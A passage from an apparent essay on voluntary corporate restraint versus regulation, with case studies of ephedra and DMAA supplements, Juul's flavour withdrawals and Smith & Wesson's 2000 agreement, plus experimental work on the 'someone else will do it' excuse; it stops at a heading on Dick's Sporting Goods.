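Suppose a strict law would be worth $100 million to the people a product harms, but campaigning for it would cost them $40 million, leaving them a gain of $60 million. If the industry makes voluntary changes worth $65 million to them, they do better by not campaigning. The industry gains too if the changes cost it $50 million and the law would have cost it $90 million. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which restraint leaves everyone better off in this way, once the cost of influencing policy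 is included. But voluntary changes worth $65 million leave more of the harm in place than a law worth $100 million would.

Maxwell and colleagues found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew, which they measured by membership in conservation groups. That fits the theory, though firms might also pollute less where more of their customers and staff care about nature. In the model, restraint is an investment. A factory that installs cleaner equipment will probably keep it, but a firm that only stops selling something can start again once the threat passes.

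*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) presents the opposite theory. If a firm can raise its rival's costs, the rival sells less and charges more straight away. A price war, by contrast, loses the firm money and may pay off only if the rival leaves. A law can raise rivals' costs. If a careful firm already tests every batch, a law that requires testing costs it nothing extra, while its rivals have to start paying for tests.

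Coate and Kleit accept the theory but consider its practical uses "extremely limited", because the facts of two well-known cases didn't fit it. But they were writing about antitrust, where a firm usually has to raise its rivals' costs through its own business dealings, whereas a government can impose costs on every seller at once.

A firm that wants such a law also needs allies with better motives. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of coalition "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that supported laws against selling alcohol. The Independent Institute explains that Baptists supported the laws because they thought alcohol was evil, and bootleggers because the laws raised their incomes. The New York deli owner who gave up cigarettes and then wanted a ban for all food shops was arguably both, and critics suspect the same of AI companies that ask for regulation.

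Innes and Sam (2008) list both motives among the reasons firms might cut pollution voluntarily. The two should look different from outside:

| | Firm wants to prevent a law | Firm wants to bind its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| What it gives up | Just enough to make a law seem unnecessary | Something its rivals still sell |
| Its position on a law | Nobody needs one | Everyone should have to follow it |
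| Expected result | Rivals stay free to sell the product | Rivals have to stop too |

A firm can also act on both motives in turn, first trying to prevent a law and then, if that fails, trying to make sure the law hurts its competitors more.

### Ephedra

American law treats dietary supplements as foods and presumes they are safe. A company can therefore sell a new supplement without first proving that it works or is safe. To ban one, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must show that it poses "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury", the legal standard that Public Citizen's *Petition Requesting Ban of Ephedra* cites. A shop's refusal to stock a supplement may be the only check on it before people take it.

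Ephedra, a herb also called ma huang, was the main ingredient in many weight-loss and energy pills. It produced modest short-term weight loss, but doctors linked it to heart attacks, strokes and seizures. Industry groups estimated that 12 million people had used it, according to Emery's *FDA ban nearly wiped out deaths, poisonings from ephedra*.

Reports of injuries from ephedra supplements accumulated in the early 1990s. In 1997 the FDA proposed to limit the dose but leave the products on sale. The agency was in a weak position because it had lost several important court cases that decade, as *Analytical Challenges and Metrological Approaches to Ensuring Dietary Supplement Quality* recounts. The injury reports were also hard to use as proof. *Pharmacokinetic and Pharmacodynamic Interactions Between Anti‐Asthma Drugs and Medicinal Plants* describes a review of 140 reports from 1997 to 1999,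 in which reviewers judged that ephedra had definitely or probably contributed to 31% of the cases. Those roughly 43 cases might worry a doctor, but they were weak evidence for persuading a court to ban a product that millions of people took.

By the early 2000s, injured customers and state attorneys general were suing ephedra manufacturers, and state health authorities were trying to restrict the strongest products. In February 2003, Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old pitcher for the Baltimore Orioles, died after taking ephedra. Within two weeks, the FDA proposed a warning label and asked for comments on whether the evidence justified going further.

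Several big retailers stopped selling ephedra that year, including 7-Eleven and GNC, the largest chain of supplement shops. In May 2003, Illinois became the first state to ban it, and New York and California passed bans later in the year. The federal ban took effect in April 2004. A court overturned it in 2005 after an industry challenge, but an appeals court upheld it in 2006.

The retailers acted before the federal ban but years after the first attempt to regulate ephedra, when stricter rules already looked likely. If they hoped to prevent a law, they failed. Their exits may have made the ban easier to pass, since a chain that no longer sells a product has little reason to defend it. But the lawsuits and Bechler's death gave legislators and retailers the same reasons to act, so the order of events is weak evidence that either group influenced the other.

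### What the poison centres recorded

According to Emery, ephedra poisonings reported to American poison centres peaked at 10,326 in 2002 and fell to 180 by 2013. Cases with major effects, which usually required intensive hospital care, also peaked in 2002, at 108. From 2008, there were three or fewer such cases a year.

Both declines began before the federal ban, so the ban can't have caused all of either one. The retailers' exits, the state bans and the publicity about Bechler could each have contributed. Jerrold Leikin, one of the researchers who compiled the figures, thought the first part of the decline might have been natural fluctuation. Separating these possible causes would take a comparison between areas, like the ones researchers made for CVS, because national totals combine their effects.

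The death counts are clearer evidence of the ban's effect. Poison centres recorded five deaths in 2001, three in 2002, six in 2003 and seven in 2004, then two in total over the next four years. The numbers are small, so the rise in 2003 could be chance, but deaths did not visibly fall after the retailers stopped selling ephedra. Smaller shops and websites could still sell it until the ban.

*Safety and effectiveness of diet and detox teas for weight loss* describes a 2021 check of 105 products sold online as containing ephedra or something like it. Some still listed ephedra or its active compounds among their ingredients.

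### The stimulant that replaced it

The poison-centre figures cover only ephedra, so they overstate the health gain if customers switched to another dangerous stimulant. Many switched to a compound called DMAA, which was first sold in 1948 as a nasal inhaler and left the American market decades ago. In 2006, two years after the ephedra ban, companies began putting it in supplements. *Boost Me*, a survey of the use of such products in German gyms, reports that by 2010 DMAA was in more than 200 products with sales of over $100 million.

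DMAA resembles ephedra in potency and in how it acts on the body. *Surveillance of the armed forces as a sentinel system* concludes that sellers apparently introduced it to replace ephedra. Sellers claimed DMAA occurred naturally in geraniums, which would have helped make it a legal supplement ingredient. The claim was false, according to *Dietary Supplement Intake, Adverse Effects, and Reasons for Use*.

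In 2013 the FDA told manufacturers to stop making and selling DMAA, after more than 100 reports of illness that included six deaths. Ephedra had produced nearly 15,000 such reports. The difference doesn't prove that DMAA was safer, because people had been taking over three billion doses of ephedra a year. But the switch to DMAA cancelled some of the benefit of removing ephedra.

Shops on American military bases stopped selling the stimulant DMAA in late 2011, after soldiers who had taken it died. GNC had dropped ephedra before the federal ban, but it kept selling DMAA after the FDA began sending warnings, and in 2013 the government seized stocks from its warehouses. *Intake of Food Supplements, Caffeine, Green Tea and Protein Products* reports that some American supplements still contained DMAA in 2016. A retailer that wants to reduce harm from stimulants needs a rule based on what a product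 does to the body, not just a ban on one ingredient, or it will have to make the same decision again every few years.

A retailer can make testing a condition of sale. In 2019 CVS, which had stopped selling tobacco five years earlier, began to require independent tests of the supplements it sold. It announced that about 7% of some 1,400 products had failed, and that it had dropped these products or had their labels corrected. Since 2024 Amazon has required supplements on its site to be verified by testing organisations. A manufacturer whose product fails CVS's test can sell it elsewhere, but Amazon is harder to avoid. Neither company can catch a substance that its tests aren't designed to detect, and tests in 2006 would not have been designed to detect DMAA.

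### Juul drops its fruit flavours

E-cigarettes heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that the user inhales. Some take replaceable cartridges, also called pods, and others are disposable. Juul Labs, which made a cartridge device that looked like a USB stick, had nearly 70% of the American market by November 2018, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018). The device was also extremely popular with teenagers.

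On 13 November 2018 Juul stopped supplying mango, fruit, creme and cucumber pods to the more than 90,000 shops that sold its products, as NACS's *Juul Labs Issues Action Plan for E-Cigarette Product Sales* (2018) reports. Customers aged 21 or over could still buy those flavors on Juul's website, which checked their age. Mint, menthol and tobacco pods stayed in the shops.

*Flavored e-cigarette sales in the United States under self-regulation* (Liber, Cahn and colleagues, 2020) used shop scanner data to track what happened next. The table shows monthly sales for all brands, as reported in the American Cancer Society's *JUUL Sales Rebounded within Weeks of Self-Imposed Flavor Ban* (2020).

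| Flavour | October 2018 | April 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | $96 million | $30 million | −$66 million |
| Mint and menthol | $96 million | $210 million | +$114 million |
| Tobacco | $48 million | $75 million | +$27 million |

Juul accounted for all of the growth in mint and menthol and 91% of the growth in tobacco flavours. Its sales passed their previous peak within 12 weeks. The market had been growing quickly, so some of this growth would have happened anyway, but Juul evidently kept most of the customers who had been buying mango.

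Rivals picked up few of Juul's lost fruit sales in the first months, but most of those sales didn't disappear, because many customers switched to flavors Juul still sold. The diversion ratio alone doesn't count this switching. When a firm withdraws one version of a product and keeps selling others, any estimate of the harm avoided also has to subtract the harm the other versions do to customers who switch to them.

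Between April and September 2019, monthly sales of fruit flavours rose from $30 million to $61 million, mainly because of NJOY, a smaller rival brand. The increase made up for almost half of the earlier fall.

### Whether fewer teenagers vaped

Scanner data don't record who uses a product. Alex Liber, who led the study, thought it "highly unlikely" that youth use had declined. But *High school students' use of JUUL pod flavors* (Morean, Bold and colleagues, 2020) found that use had fallen at four Connecticut high schools, based on surveys of about 3,100 students before the withdrawal and a similar number after it. The share who had used a Juul in the past month fell from 30.2% to 25.6%, and the share who had used any vaping device fell from 34.0% to 29.7%.

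Among students who used Juul, the share using mango pods fell from 63% to 37%, while the share using mint rose from 62% to 69%. Fewer students used Juul by then. As a share of all students, mango use roughly halved, from about 19% to 9%, and mint use barely changed, from about 19% to 18%. Some students probably switched to mint while others gave up Juul.

There was no comparison group, and the national figures moved in the opposite direction. *E-cigarette Unit Sales, by Product and Flavor Type* (Ali, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) cites surveys in which current e-cigarette use among high school students rose from 20.8% in 2018 to 27.5% in 2019. Juul's withdrawal may have limited that rise, but it didn't stop it. Mango remained easy to get. Over a third of the Connecticut students who used Juul still used mango five months or more after it had left the shops.

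### Altria leaves the market and buys into Juul

A few weeks before Juul acted, the tobacco company Altria announced that it would withdraw its pod products because they might appeal to minors. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that Altria would keep them off the market until the FDA authorised them "or the youth issue is otherwise addressed". In December 2018, Altria bought 35% of Juul.

The FDA's commissioner objected in a letter to Altria, writing that the company's plans with Juul "contradict the commitments you made" (FDA, 2019). Altria had stopped selling its own pods because they appealed to teenagers, and then acquired a share of the profits from Juul, the brand most teenage pod users chose.

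The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, alleged that Juul had demanded the withdrawal as a condition of the deal. The companies replied in their *Post-Trial Brief of Respondents Altria Group, Inc. and Juul Labs, Inc* that Altria had acted on the FDA's concerns. An administrative judge dismissed the charges in 2022, so the allegation should not count as established. Still, the dispute shows how hard it can be to tell restraint from a business deal, even with access to a company's internal documents.

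### Mint, and the rule that left out disposables

In September 2019 the Trump administration announced a plan to take all e-cigarette flavours except tobacco off the market, including mint and menthol. On 17 October Juul stopped selling the four sweet flavours online as well. It also promised not to lobby the administration on the new policy, according to AAFP's *JUUL Suspends U.S. Sales of Non-tobacco, Non-menthol Flavors*.

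Three weeks later Juul stopped selling mint pods, days after a national survey showed how popular mint was with teenagers. This was a much bigger sacrifice, because mint made up 70% of the company's pod sales, according to a CNBC figure cited in CSP Daily News' *Juul Pulls Mint Pods*.

On 2 January 2020 the FDA announced it would act against cartridges in any flavour except tobacco and menthol. Ali and colleagues found that mint's share of cartridge sales fell from 47.6% in August 2019 to 0.3% in May 2020, while menthol's rose from 10.7% to 61.8%. Morean and colleagues note that Juul's mint and menthol pods contained similar amounts of menthol. But only about one in ten students who used Juul had chosen menthol, so the change of flavour may still have put some teenagers off.

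The policy did not give the same priority to flavoured disposables. According to Consultant360, the FDA wanted to spare small manufacturers such as vape shops, which mostly sold products without cartridges. *E-cigarette Unit Sales by Product and Flavor Type, and Top-Selling Brands* (Ali, Seidenberg and colleagues, 2023) documented a subsequent shift to disposables, which rose from 24.7% of units sold in January 2020 to 51.8% in December 2022. Sales of disposables grew from about 3.8 million to 11.8 million units every four weeks, while cartridge sales fell only from 11.7 million to 10.9 million. By December 2022, about 80% of disposables sold came in fruit, sweet or other flavours that the policy had barred from cartridges.

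These figures leave out vape shops and websites, and they count a disposable that lasts thousands of puffs as one unit, so the true shift was probably larger. Disposables' share had started to rise in August 2019, after Juul took mango out of shops but before the FDA acted.

Puff Bar was the first brand to gain. It stopped selling online in the United States in July 2020, the month the FDA sent warning letters to makers of disposables. It then came back with synthetic nicotine to get around the agency's rules, as *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration enforcement policy on flavored e-cigarettes* describes. By 2021 young people used it more than any other brand, according to *Detecting changes in tobacco product marketplace prominence*. A year later Elf Bar was the best-selling disposable.

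Kasza, Hammond and colleagues (2023), in *Youth Use of e-Cigarette Flavor and Device Combinations and Brands*, followed the same young people from 2019 to 2021. Of the 291 who had used sweet-flavoured cartridges in 2019, 52% still vaped two years later, compared with 48% of those who had used other products. Of the sweet-flavoured cartridge users who still vaped, 84% had switched to products the policy did not prioritise. So the policy changed what teenagers used without making them noticeably more likely to quit.

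Yet vaping among 14- to 17-year-olds fell from 12% to 6% over the same period. Possible reasons include the pandemic, an outbreak of lung injuries linked to vaping and a higher legal age for buying tobacco. The decline has lasted, and Bentley (2026), in *Flavored vapes and pouches are abundant. Youth use is near record lows*, uses it to argue that flavour bans are unnecessary. But he works for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, and youth use might be even lower without the flavours. Still, the fall in youth vaping after 2019 is poor evidence that either Juul's withdrawals or the FDA's policy worked.

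The FDA has since become more willing to accept safeguards in place of a ban. In May 2026 it authorised fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes for the first time, made by Glas. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) reported that smokers who used the fruit flavours were not significantly more likely to switch from cigarettes than those who used tobacco flavour. The agency accepted the flavours anyway because users have to unlock each device, which it thought would keep young people away. In August it authorised a new Juul with age verification, though only with tobacco and menthol cartridges, according to CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026).

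### Restraint or avoidance

No law required Juul's withdrawals in 2018 and 2019. Each time, its chief executive said the aim was to keep the product away from minors, but the timing suggests another aim. The first withdrawal came days after an FDA deadline and shortly before an expected plan to ban flavoured e-cigarettes from convenience stores. The withdrawals of autumn 2019 came after the administration had announced that the flavours would have to come off the market. *Surveillance of U.S. Corporate Filings Provides a Proactive Approach* reports that in 2018 Juul also deleted its social media posts, renamed flavours and aimed its advertising at older smokers, and concludes that the company appeared to be trying to pre-empt regulation.

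Juul's choice of flavours fits this explanation too. In 2018 it gave up mango but kept mint, and in October 2019 it again tried to keep mint. The American Lung Association called the October decision a "Hail Mary" attempt to save the flavours most popular with young people. When Juul dropped mint in November, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids wrote in *Juul’s Decision to End Sales of Mint Pods Is Not a Substitute* (2019) that the company knew it would soon have to do so.

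Critics dismiss Juul's decision on mint too easily. The FDA began to enforce its policy in early February 2020, so Juul gave up about three months of sales of its most popular flavour. It also could not be sure in November that the policy would cover mint. The original plan had included menthol, which was dropped after what KFF Health News' *Juul To Voluntarily Stop Selling Mint-Flavored Pods* called intense lobbying by the industry. Still, three months of lost sales would be a small price if it improved Juul's standing with the FDA, which would decide whether the company could stay in business.

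There is less evidence that Juul wanted to bind its rivals. Convenience Store News' *Juul Pulls Its Mint-Flavored Pods From the Market* reported that Juul promised to support the coming policy, which put pressure on other cartridge makers, such as NJOY, to give up the fruit flavours that had helped them grow at Juul's expense. But the policy left out disposables, which Juul would have included if it could have written the rule for its own benefit. By December 2022 Vuse, another cartridge brand, had overtaken Juul, and two disposable brands were among the five best sellers.

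## Whether a refusal changes what others think acceptable

After Juul took its fruit pods out of shops, NJOY sold more of its own. A company in NJOY's position can argue that teenagers would have got fruit flavours from somebody, so it did no extra harm by selling them. This is the replacement excuse, "if I don't do it, someone else will". A firm that refuses to sell may make the excuse harder for its rivals to use. If so, its refusal could restrain them without any law, even in a market where they could take all its customers.

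### The excuse as an argument

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George is against such weapons. But if he refuses, the post will go to another chemist, who has no scruples and will push the research forward faster. The argument for taking the job has three steps:

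1. An act is wrong only if refusing to do it would prevent some harm.
2. If George refuses, someone else will do the same research at least as well.
3. So his refusal would prevent no harm, and it isn't wrong for him to take the job.

George might even have a duty to take the job, because the other chemist would work faster. A careful firm is in the same position if its rivals do more harm per sale and would pick up nearly all its customers.

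Jonathan Glover defended the idea that only consequences matter in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He accepted that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but thought people often overlook some of the consequences, as Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on the essay, explains.

### Where the argument can fail

George knows who will take the post if he refuses it, because there is one other candidate. A firm rarely knows this much about what would happen if it stopped selling a product. Even if rivals picked up three quarters of CVS's cigarette sales, the excuse that someone else would have made the sale is false for the other quarter. A firm that profits from a product also has a reason to overestimate how quickly others would replace its sales.

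The prediction that other firms will keep selling is sometimes true only because every firm makes it. If ten firms each keep selling because they expect the other nine to, each is right about the others. But all ten might stop if each expected the others to stop.

People can also easily mistake a small contribution for none. Glover imagined 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have 100 beans for lunch. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits take every lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit does as much harm as if he had stolen one whole lunch.

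Other outcomes depend on a threshold. Suppose a manufacturer will discontinue a poisonous product once ten retailers have dropped it. The first nine refusals change nothing and the tenth ends production. A retailer that doesn't know how many others will refuse has some chance of providing the refusal needed to end production, which would stop far more sales than its own. If it knows that nobody else will refuse, it has no such chance.

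Glover also considered fairness. Someone who stops helping to push a broken-down car makes the others push harder, but not voting puts no extra burden on other voters. A firm that keeps selling after its rivals have stopped is more like the person who stops pushing, because it undoes part of what its rivals gave up profit to achieve.

Williams denied that only results count. George has built his life around certain convictions, and Williams argued that a theory undermines his integrity if it requires him to set them aside whenever someone else would act worse. This argument can justify a refusal that prevents nothing. It is harder to apply to a company, which has no conscience of its own, although its staff do.

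For a firm, the most important reply is probably that its example may influence others. Glover described spirals, in which an act that seems to make no difference has large effects because others react to it. For example, a party that loses a few votes starts to look like a wasted vote, so it loses more. If one shop stopped selling a product, the product could similarly look less respectable, leading a second shop to drop it. The first refusal would then have prevented harm, and the excuse would fail even for someone who cares only about results. Whether people react this way is an empirical question, and economists have tested parts of it in the laboratory.

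### Whether markets make people less moral

In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech asked people to choose between €10 and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the experimenters kept alive any that participants saved. When people decided alone, 46.0% (57 of 124) took the money. In a market version, a seller and a buyer bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72.2% of sellers (26 of 36) were willing at least once to accept €10 or less.

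In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) pointed out that the people who decided alone had done so only once. They ran both versions for one round and for ten, and used a different harm. Subjects in Zurich could share 20 francs with another person, or give up the money so that the experimenters would donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery.

| Share willing to accept 10 francs or less | One round | Ten rounds |
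|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made little or no difference when the number of rounds was held equal. The ten-round figures are high partly because they use each subject's least generous round. With the median round instead, the share was about 57% in both versions.

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) studied a more shop-like market, in which sellers could offer a cheap product that harmed a third party or a more expensive one that didn't. According to Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman's summary in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), Swiss buyers made the fair choice 14 percentage points more often when they decided alone than in the market, though the gap wasn't significant in every analysis. The market had a slightly larger effect in China. Fair and unfair products coexisted, so careful sellers did not lose all their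 buyers to cheaper rivals.

Results like these depend heavily on how researchers set up the experiment. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked independent teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 participants. In one experiment, people reported how many puzzles they had solved. In the competitive version, they earned a bonus for reporting more than someone else, which gave them an extra reason to lie.

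On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147). Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. At 0.085, a randomly chosen person from the group without competition would behave better than one from the competitive group about 52% of the time.

The true effect also varied between designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition improves behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. The half of the designs that other teams rated higher showed no clear effect. A single experiment with mice or leprosy patients is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

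Most of this work doesn't test the excuse that someone else will do the harm if you don't. In the bargaining experiments, either person could save the mouse or pay for the surgery by refusing to agree.

### Whether a norm takes the excuse away

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Neuber and Szech tested a situation in which one person's refusal was unlikely to change the outcome. People in groups of eight decided at the same time whether to take money, and if even one person took it, eight mice died. Significantly more people took the money than when each decided alone about one mouse.

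If 46% of the others would choose the money, as in the 2013 experiment, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.54⁷, or about 1.3%. One person's refusal then saves about a tenth of a mouse on average, so someone who cares only about results has far less reason to refuse than when deciding alone. In an earlier experiment that Ziegler and colleagues describe, almost a third of participants even paid to make their own choice less decisive.

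Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, asked whether a social norm can stop people from excusing a selfish act on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. In a series of experiments, subjects could act selfishly, and in some situations another subject could do so if they declined. The researchers compared how subjects behaved when a norm condemned the selfish act with how they behaved when no norm did.

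A high rate of selfishness wouldn't by itself show that people were using the excuse that somebody else would take the money anyway. If 40% take it whether or not somebody can replace them, they are selfish for other reasons. If the share rises from 40% to 60% when somebody can, a fifth of the subjects took the money because they could be replaced. A norm weakens the excuse if it shrinks that rise, even if many people still take the money.

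An earlier version of the paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reported that subjects were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could otherwise do so, but that they did not use this excuse where a norm classed the act as immoral. The published article is more cautious and calls the data "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse. The caution is sensible because the claim depends on comparing the excuse's effect with and without a norm, which takes many more subjects than measuring a single effect.

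The pattern makes sense if norms apply to acts as well as results. Someone who believes that nobody should sell cigarettes to children won't find it more acceptable because the shop next door does it. But people with no settled view of an act have to judge it by its results, and then it matters a great deal whether someone else would do the same thing anyway. So the excuse should work better for a payday lender, whose product economists disagree about, than for a shop that sells cigarettes to 12-year-olds.

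Ziegler and colleagues found that a norm sometimes does not restrain people at all. In their markets, five buyers and five sellers could trade up to 15 units, or five in the smallest version. Each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. The first trades gave the buyer and seller €3.80 to share, and the last gave them €0.20.

| Most units one person could trade | Share of possible units traded | People who tried to trade for a share of €0.20 |
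|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 16% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 32% |
| 15 (the whole market) | 99% | 83% |

With a limit of one or three units, a trader who refused reduced the number of possible trades. Without a real limit, others could make all the trades the refuser gave up. When deciding alone, only 9% of the people in the unlimited market would cancel a donation for €0.20. Afterwards, people in this market rated such trades as socially inappropriate, just as people in the limited markets did, and one wrote that the selfishness had "almost made me cry".

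The two studies may disagree because their norms differed in strength. The traders disapproved only mildly, with an average rating close to "somewhat socially inappropriate". They also watched other people trade round after round, which may have influenced them more than what those people said they approved of. If so, a norm that firms openly break every day won't weaken the excuse much, and a refusal has to change what rivals expect each other to do in order to weaken it.

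### What a firm's refusal could add

Ziegler and colleagues directly tested whether people are more likely to trade when they expect others to. Before a late trade in the unlimited market, they told some traders about an earlier session in which almost everyone had tried to trade at that point, and others about a session in which nobody had. The first group expected about 7.3 other people to trade, and the second about 3.6. Among those who had to move first, 70% of the first group tried to trade, compared with 44% of the second. The effect weakened later, probably because traders saw that others were still trading.

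This is the best experimental evidence that restraint can spread, but nobody in that earlier session had traded, whereas a careful firm holds back alone. The researchers estimate that each additional person whom traders expected to be active made them about 5.5 percentage points more likely to trade. If one of ten traders visibly stopped, the other nine would each become 5.5 points less likely to trade, so on average about 0.5 more traders would stop. That might lead others to stop too, but those who remained could still make every trade. In a market like this, harm falls only if nearly everyone on one side stops, but where rivals can't expand, each refusal reduces harm immediately.

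A refusal can also correct mistaken beliefs about how selfish other people are. People who had been in the markets with several units per trader overestimated how selfish others were. They had seen the trades but not the reluctance behind them. A firm that leaves a market and gives a moral reason reveals some of that reluctance. Target gave rivals no such information when it dropped cigarettes to save labour.

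Saying that others would do it anyway may make a harmful choice seem more acceptable. In *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025), 2,369 people in Germany chose between a cheap product with high carbon emissions and a more expensive one with lower emissions. Those who read that someone else might take a flight if they didn't were 5.5 points more likely to choose the flight than people who read nothing, and their estimate of how many others would choose it was 3.7 points higher. The effect was similar but less certain for T-shirts, and there was no clear effect for apples. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that a firm that defends a product by saying others would sell it anyway makes it easier for others to sell it.

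### From students to companies

Subjects in these experiments usually risked €20 or less and stayed anonymous, so a student who broke a norm lost little except self-respect. A company that breaks one can lose customers and staff or draw a regulator's attention, so norms may restrain companies more than the experiments suggest. Workers can also demand higher pay for work they think is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment in which this wage premium emerged without the researchers imposing it.

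But a company has far more to lose by refusing. A manager who refuses may have to give up millions in profit and dismiss people, and can cite a duty to shareholders as a reason not to. Boards and committees also spread responsibility, as the groups of eight did. We can't tell from the experiments whether these pressures outweigh the threat to a company's reputation.

Participants in the laboratory also knew that a trade cancelled a vaccine donation, so the harm was beyond dispute. Companies often dispute that their product does harm, which can keep a norm from forming. The experiments also lasted only an hour or two, while an industry's norms may take years to change. Only evidence from real markets can show whether one firm's refusal starts that change. Dick's Sporting Goods may have started one among the gun retailers that followed it, and Anthropic hopes its "race to the top" will do the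 same.

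## When others follow or retaliate: firearms

When Smith & Wesson agreed in March 2000 to make and sell its guns more carefully, no rival followed and many of its customers left. The federal housing department (HUD, 2000), which led the negotiations, called the company America's largest gun manufacturer. Smith & Wesson faced more than 30 lawsuits, many from cities that wanted the gun industry to pay the costs of shootings, and it accepted the limits partly because it hoped the agreement would end them. The case still shows what can happen to a firm that accepts limits alone, because the agreement bound none of its competitors.

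### What Smith & Wesson promised

Some of the promises concerned the guns themselves. Smith & Wesson would fit locks and hidden serial numbers, and spend 2% of its revenue on "smart guns" that only an authorised person can fire. Within three years, all its new designs would use that technology.

The rules for dealers were more ambitious. A shop that wanted to stock Smith & Wesson guns had to train its staff, lock up its stock and sell at gun shows only if every seller there ran background checks. A customer who bought several handguns could take one home right away but had to wait two weeks for the rest. Smith & Wesson would also act against dealers whose guns turned up unusually often in crimes. HUD estimated that 1.2% of dealers sold 57% of the guns used in crimes, so cutting off a few shops could in theory have done a lot of good.

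This would have made the company a gatekeeper, but a much weaker one than Apple. About 22,000 retailers stocked its products, according to the trade journalist Hausman, and any of them could drop the brand and sell Rugers and Glocks instead.

The deal infuriated many gun owners, including Smith & Wesson customers. In *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000), the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm called it "a futile act of craven self-interest". Opponents said that the dealer rules would cover every gun in a shop, whoever made it. Smith & Wesson replied that some of the rules applied only to its own products. That reply led a gun-control group, which might have been expected to support the settlement, to call it a sham. The Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* points out that the company already supplied trigger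 locks with all its handguns.

### Where its customers went

The Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history critical of the gun industry, repeats an estimate that sales fell by nearly 40% the following year. Production figures show a more complicated pattern. The table draws on ATF's *Annual Firearms Manufacturing and Export Report Year 2000* (2002) and *Annual Firearms Manufacturing and Export Report Year 2001* (2003), the federal firearms bureau's counts of guns that American factories made and shipped.

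| | 2000 | 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith & Wesson revolvers | 130,587 | 92,325 | −29% |
| Ruger revolvers | 112,113 | 150,844 | +35% |
| All revolvers | 318,960 | 320,143 | 0% |
| Smith & Wesson pistols | 90,406 | 63,235 | −30% |
| All pistols | 962,901 | 626,836 | −35% |

Smith & Wesson's pistol output fell in 2001, but other makers' output fell slightly more on average. The revolver figures are more informative because total output stayed flat. Smith & Wesson made about 38,000 fewer revolvers and Ruger about 39,000 more, which suggests a diversion ratio close to 1. One would expect this from a boycott, since people angry about gun control had no reason to stop buying guns.

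The match is probably less close than it looks. American revolver exports fell by about 15,000 that year, and Smith & Wesson was the largest exporter, so it may have lost some of its sales abroad. The figures also leave out imported guns.

Comparing 2001 with 2000 also misses the start of the boycott in March 2000. Hausman reports that the company made 133,477 pistols in 1998. By 2000 its output had fallen by about a third, although the industry made roughly as many pistols as before. Some of that decline may have come before the agreement, but the company blamed the backlash for part of its troubles. "The whole industry has been off this year. But we've been off more," a spokesman said in May 2001, according to ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry*.

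That month Tomkins, the British owner of Smith & Wesson, sold the company for $15 million, having paid more than $100 million for it in 1987. The buyer also guaranteed a $30 million debt, so the real price was higher than the $15 million usually quoted. The lawsuits and the weak market must also have lowered the price. Ed Shultz, the chief executive who had signed the agreement, had already left.

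### Why no rival followed

Glock took part in the talks and briefly considered signing, but refused within days of the announcement. Andrew Cuomo, then the housing secretary, later wrote that the other manufacturers had decided to wait for the presidential election. They expected George W. Bush to protect them from the lawsuits if he won.

Waiting made sense for the other manufacturers even if they weren't sure Bush would win. Suppose a manufacturer expected to lose $30 million from a boycott if it signed, and $50 million from lawsuits if it didn't sign and Bush lost. With an even chance of a Bush victory, waiting would cost it $25 million on average, which is less than the cost of signing. Smith & Wesson signed first, and the backlash against it made signing look more expensive, so its example may have discouraged the others.

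The manufacturers' bet succeeded. The Bush administration abandoned the agreement, and Smith & Wesson's annual report, *Form 10-KSB* (2002), says that about 28 states had passed laws against city lawsuits of this kind. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which shields gun makers and dealers from many lawsuits over crimes that others commit with their products. Smith & Wesson's restraint is not to blame for this law, because the industry had already won similar protection in 13 states by 2000.

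Smith & Wesson didn't even get all the relief from lawsuits it had bargained for. In June 2000, HUD's *Cuomo and Street Announce Philadelphia Joins Communities Dropping Lawsuits* (2000) reported that 17 local governments had dropped their suits. But according to the company's 2002 annual report, nine of the cities and counties that signed the agreement had sued the company, and none of them had dismissed it from its case on the agreed terms. Boston, which had settled separately, dropped its case against Smith & Wesson in 2002, but it also dropped the other manufacturers, which had made no concessions.

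The company recovered once it had a new owner and no longer had to follow the agreement. Demand for guns rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the company's monthly output grew from about 10,600 handguns to 13,400, but it was still trying to win back customers who had switched.

### Dick's Sporting Goods

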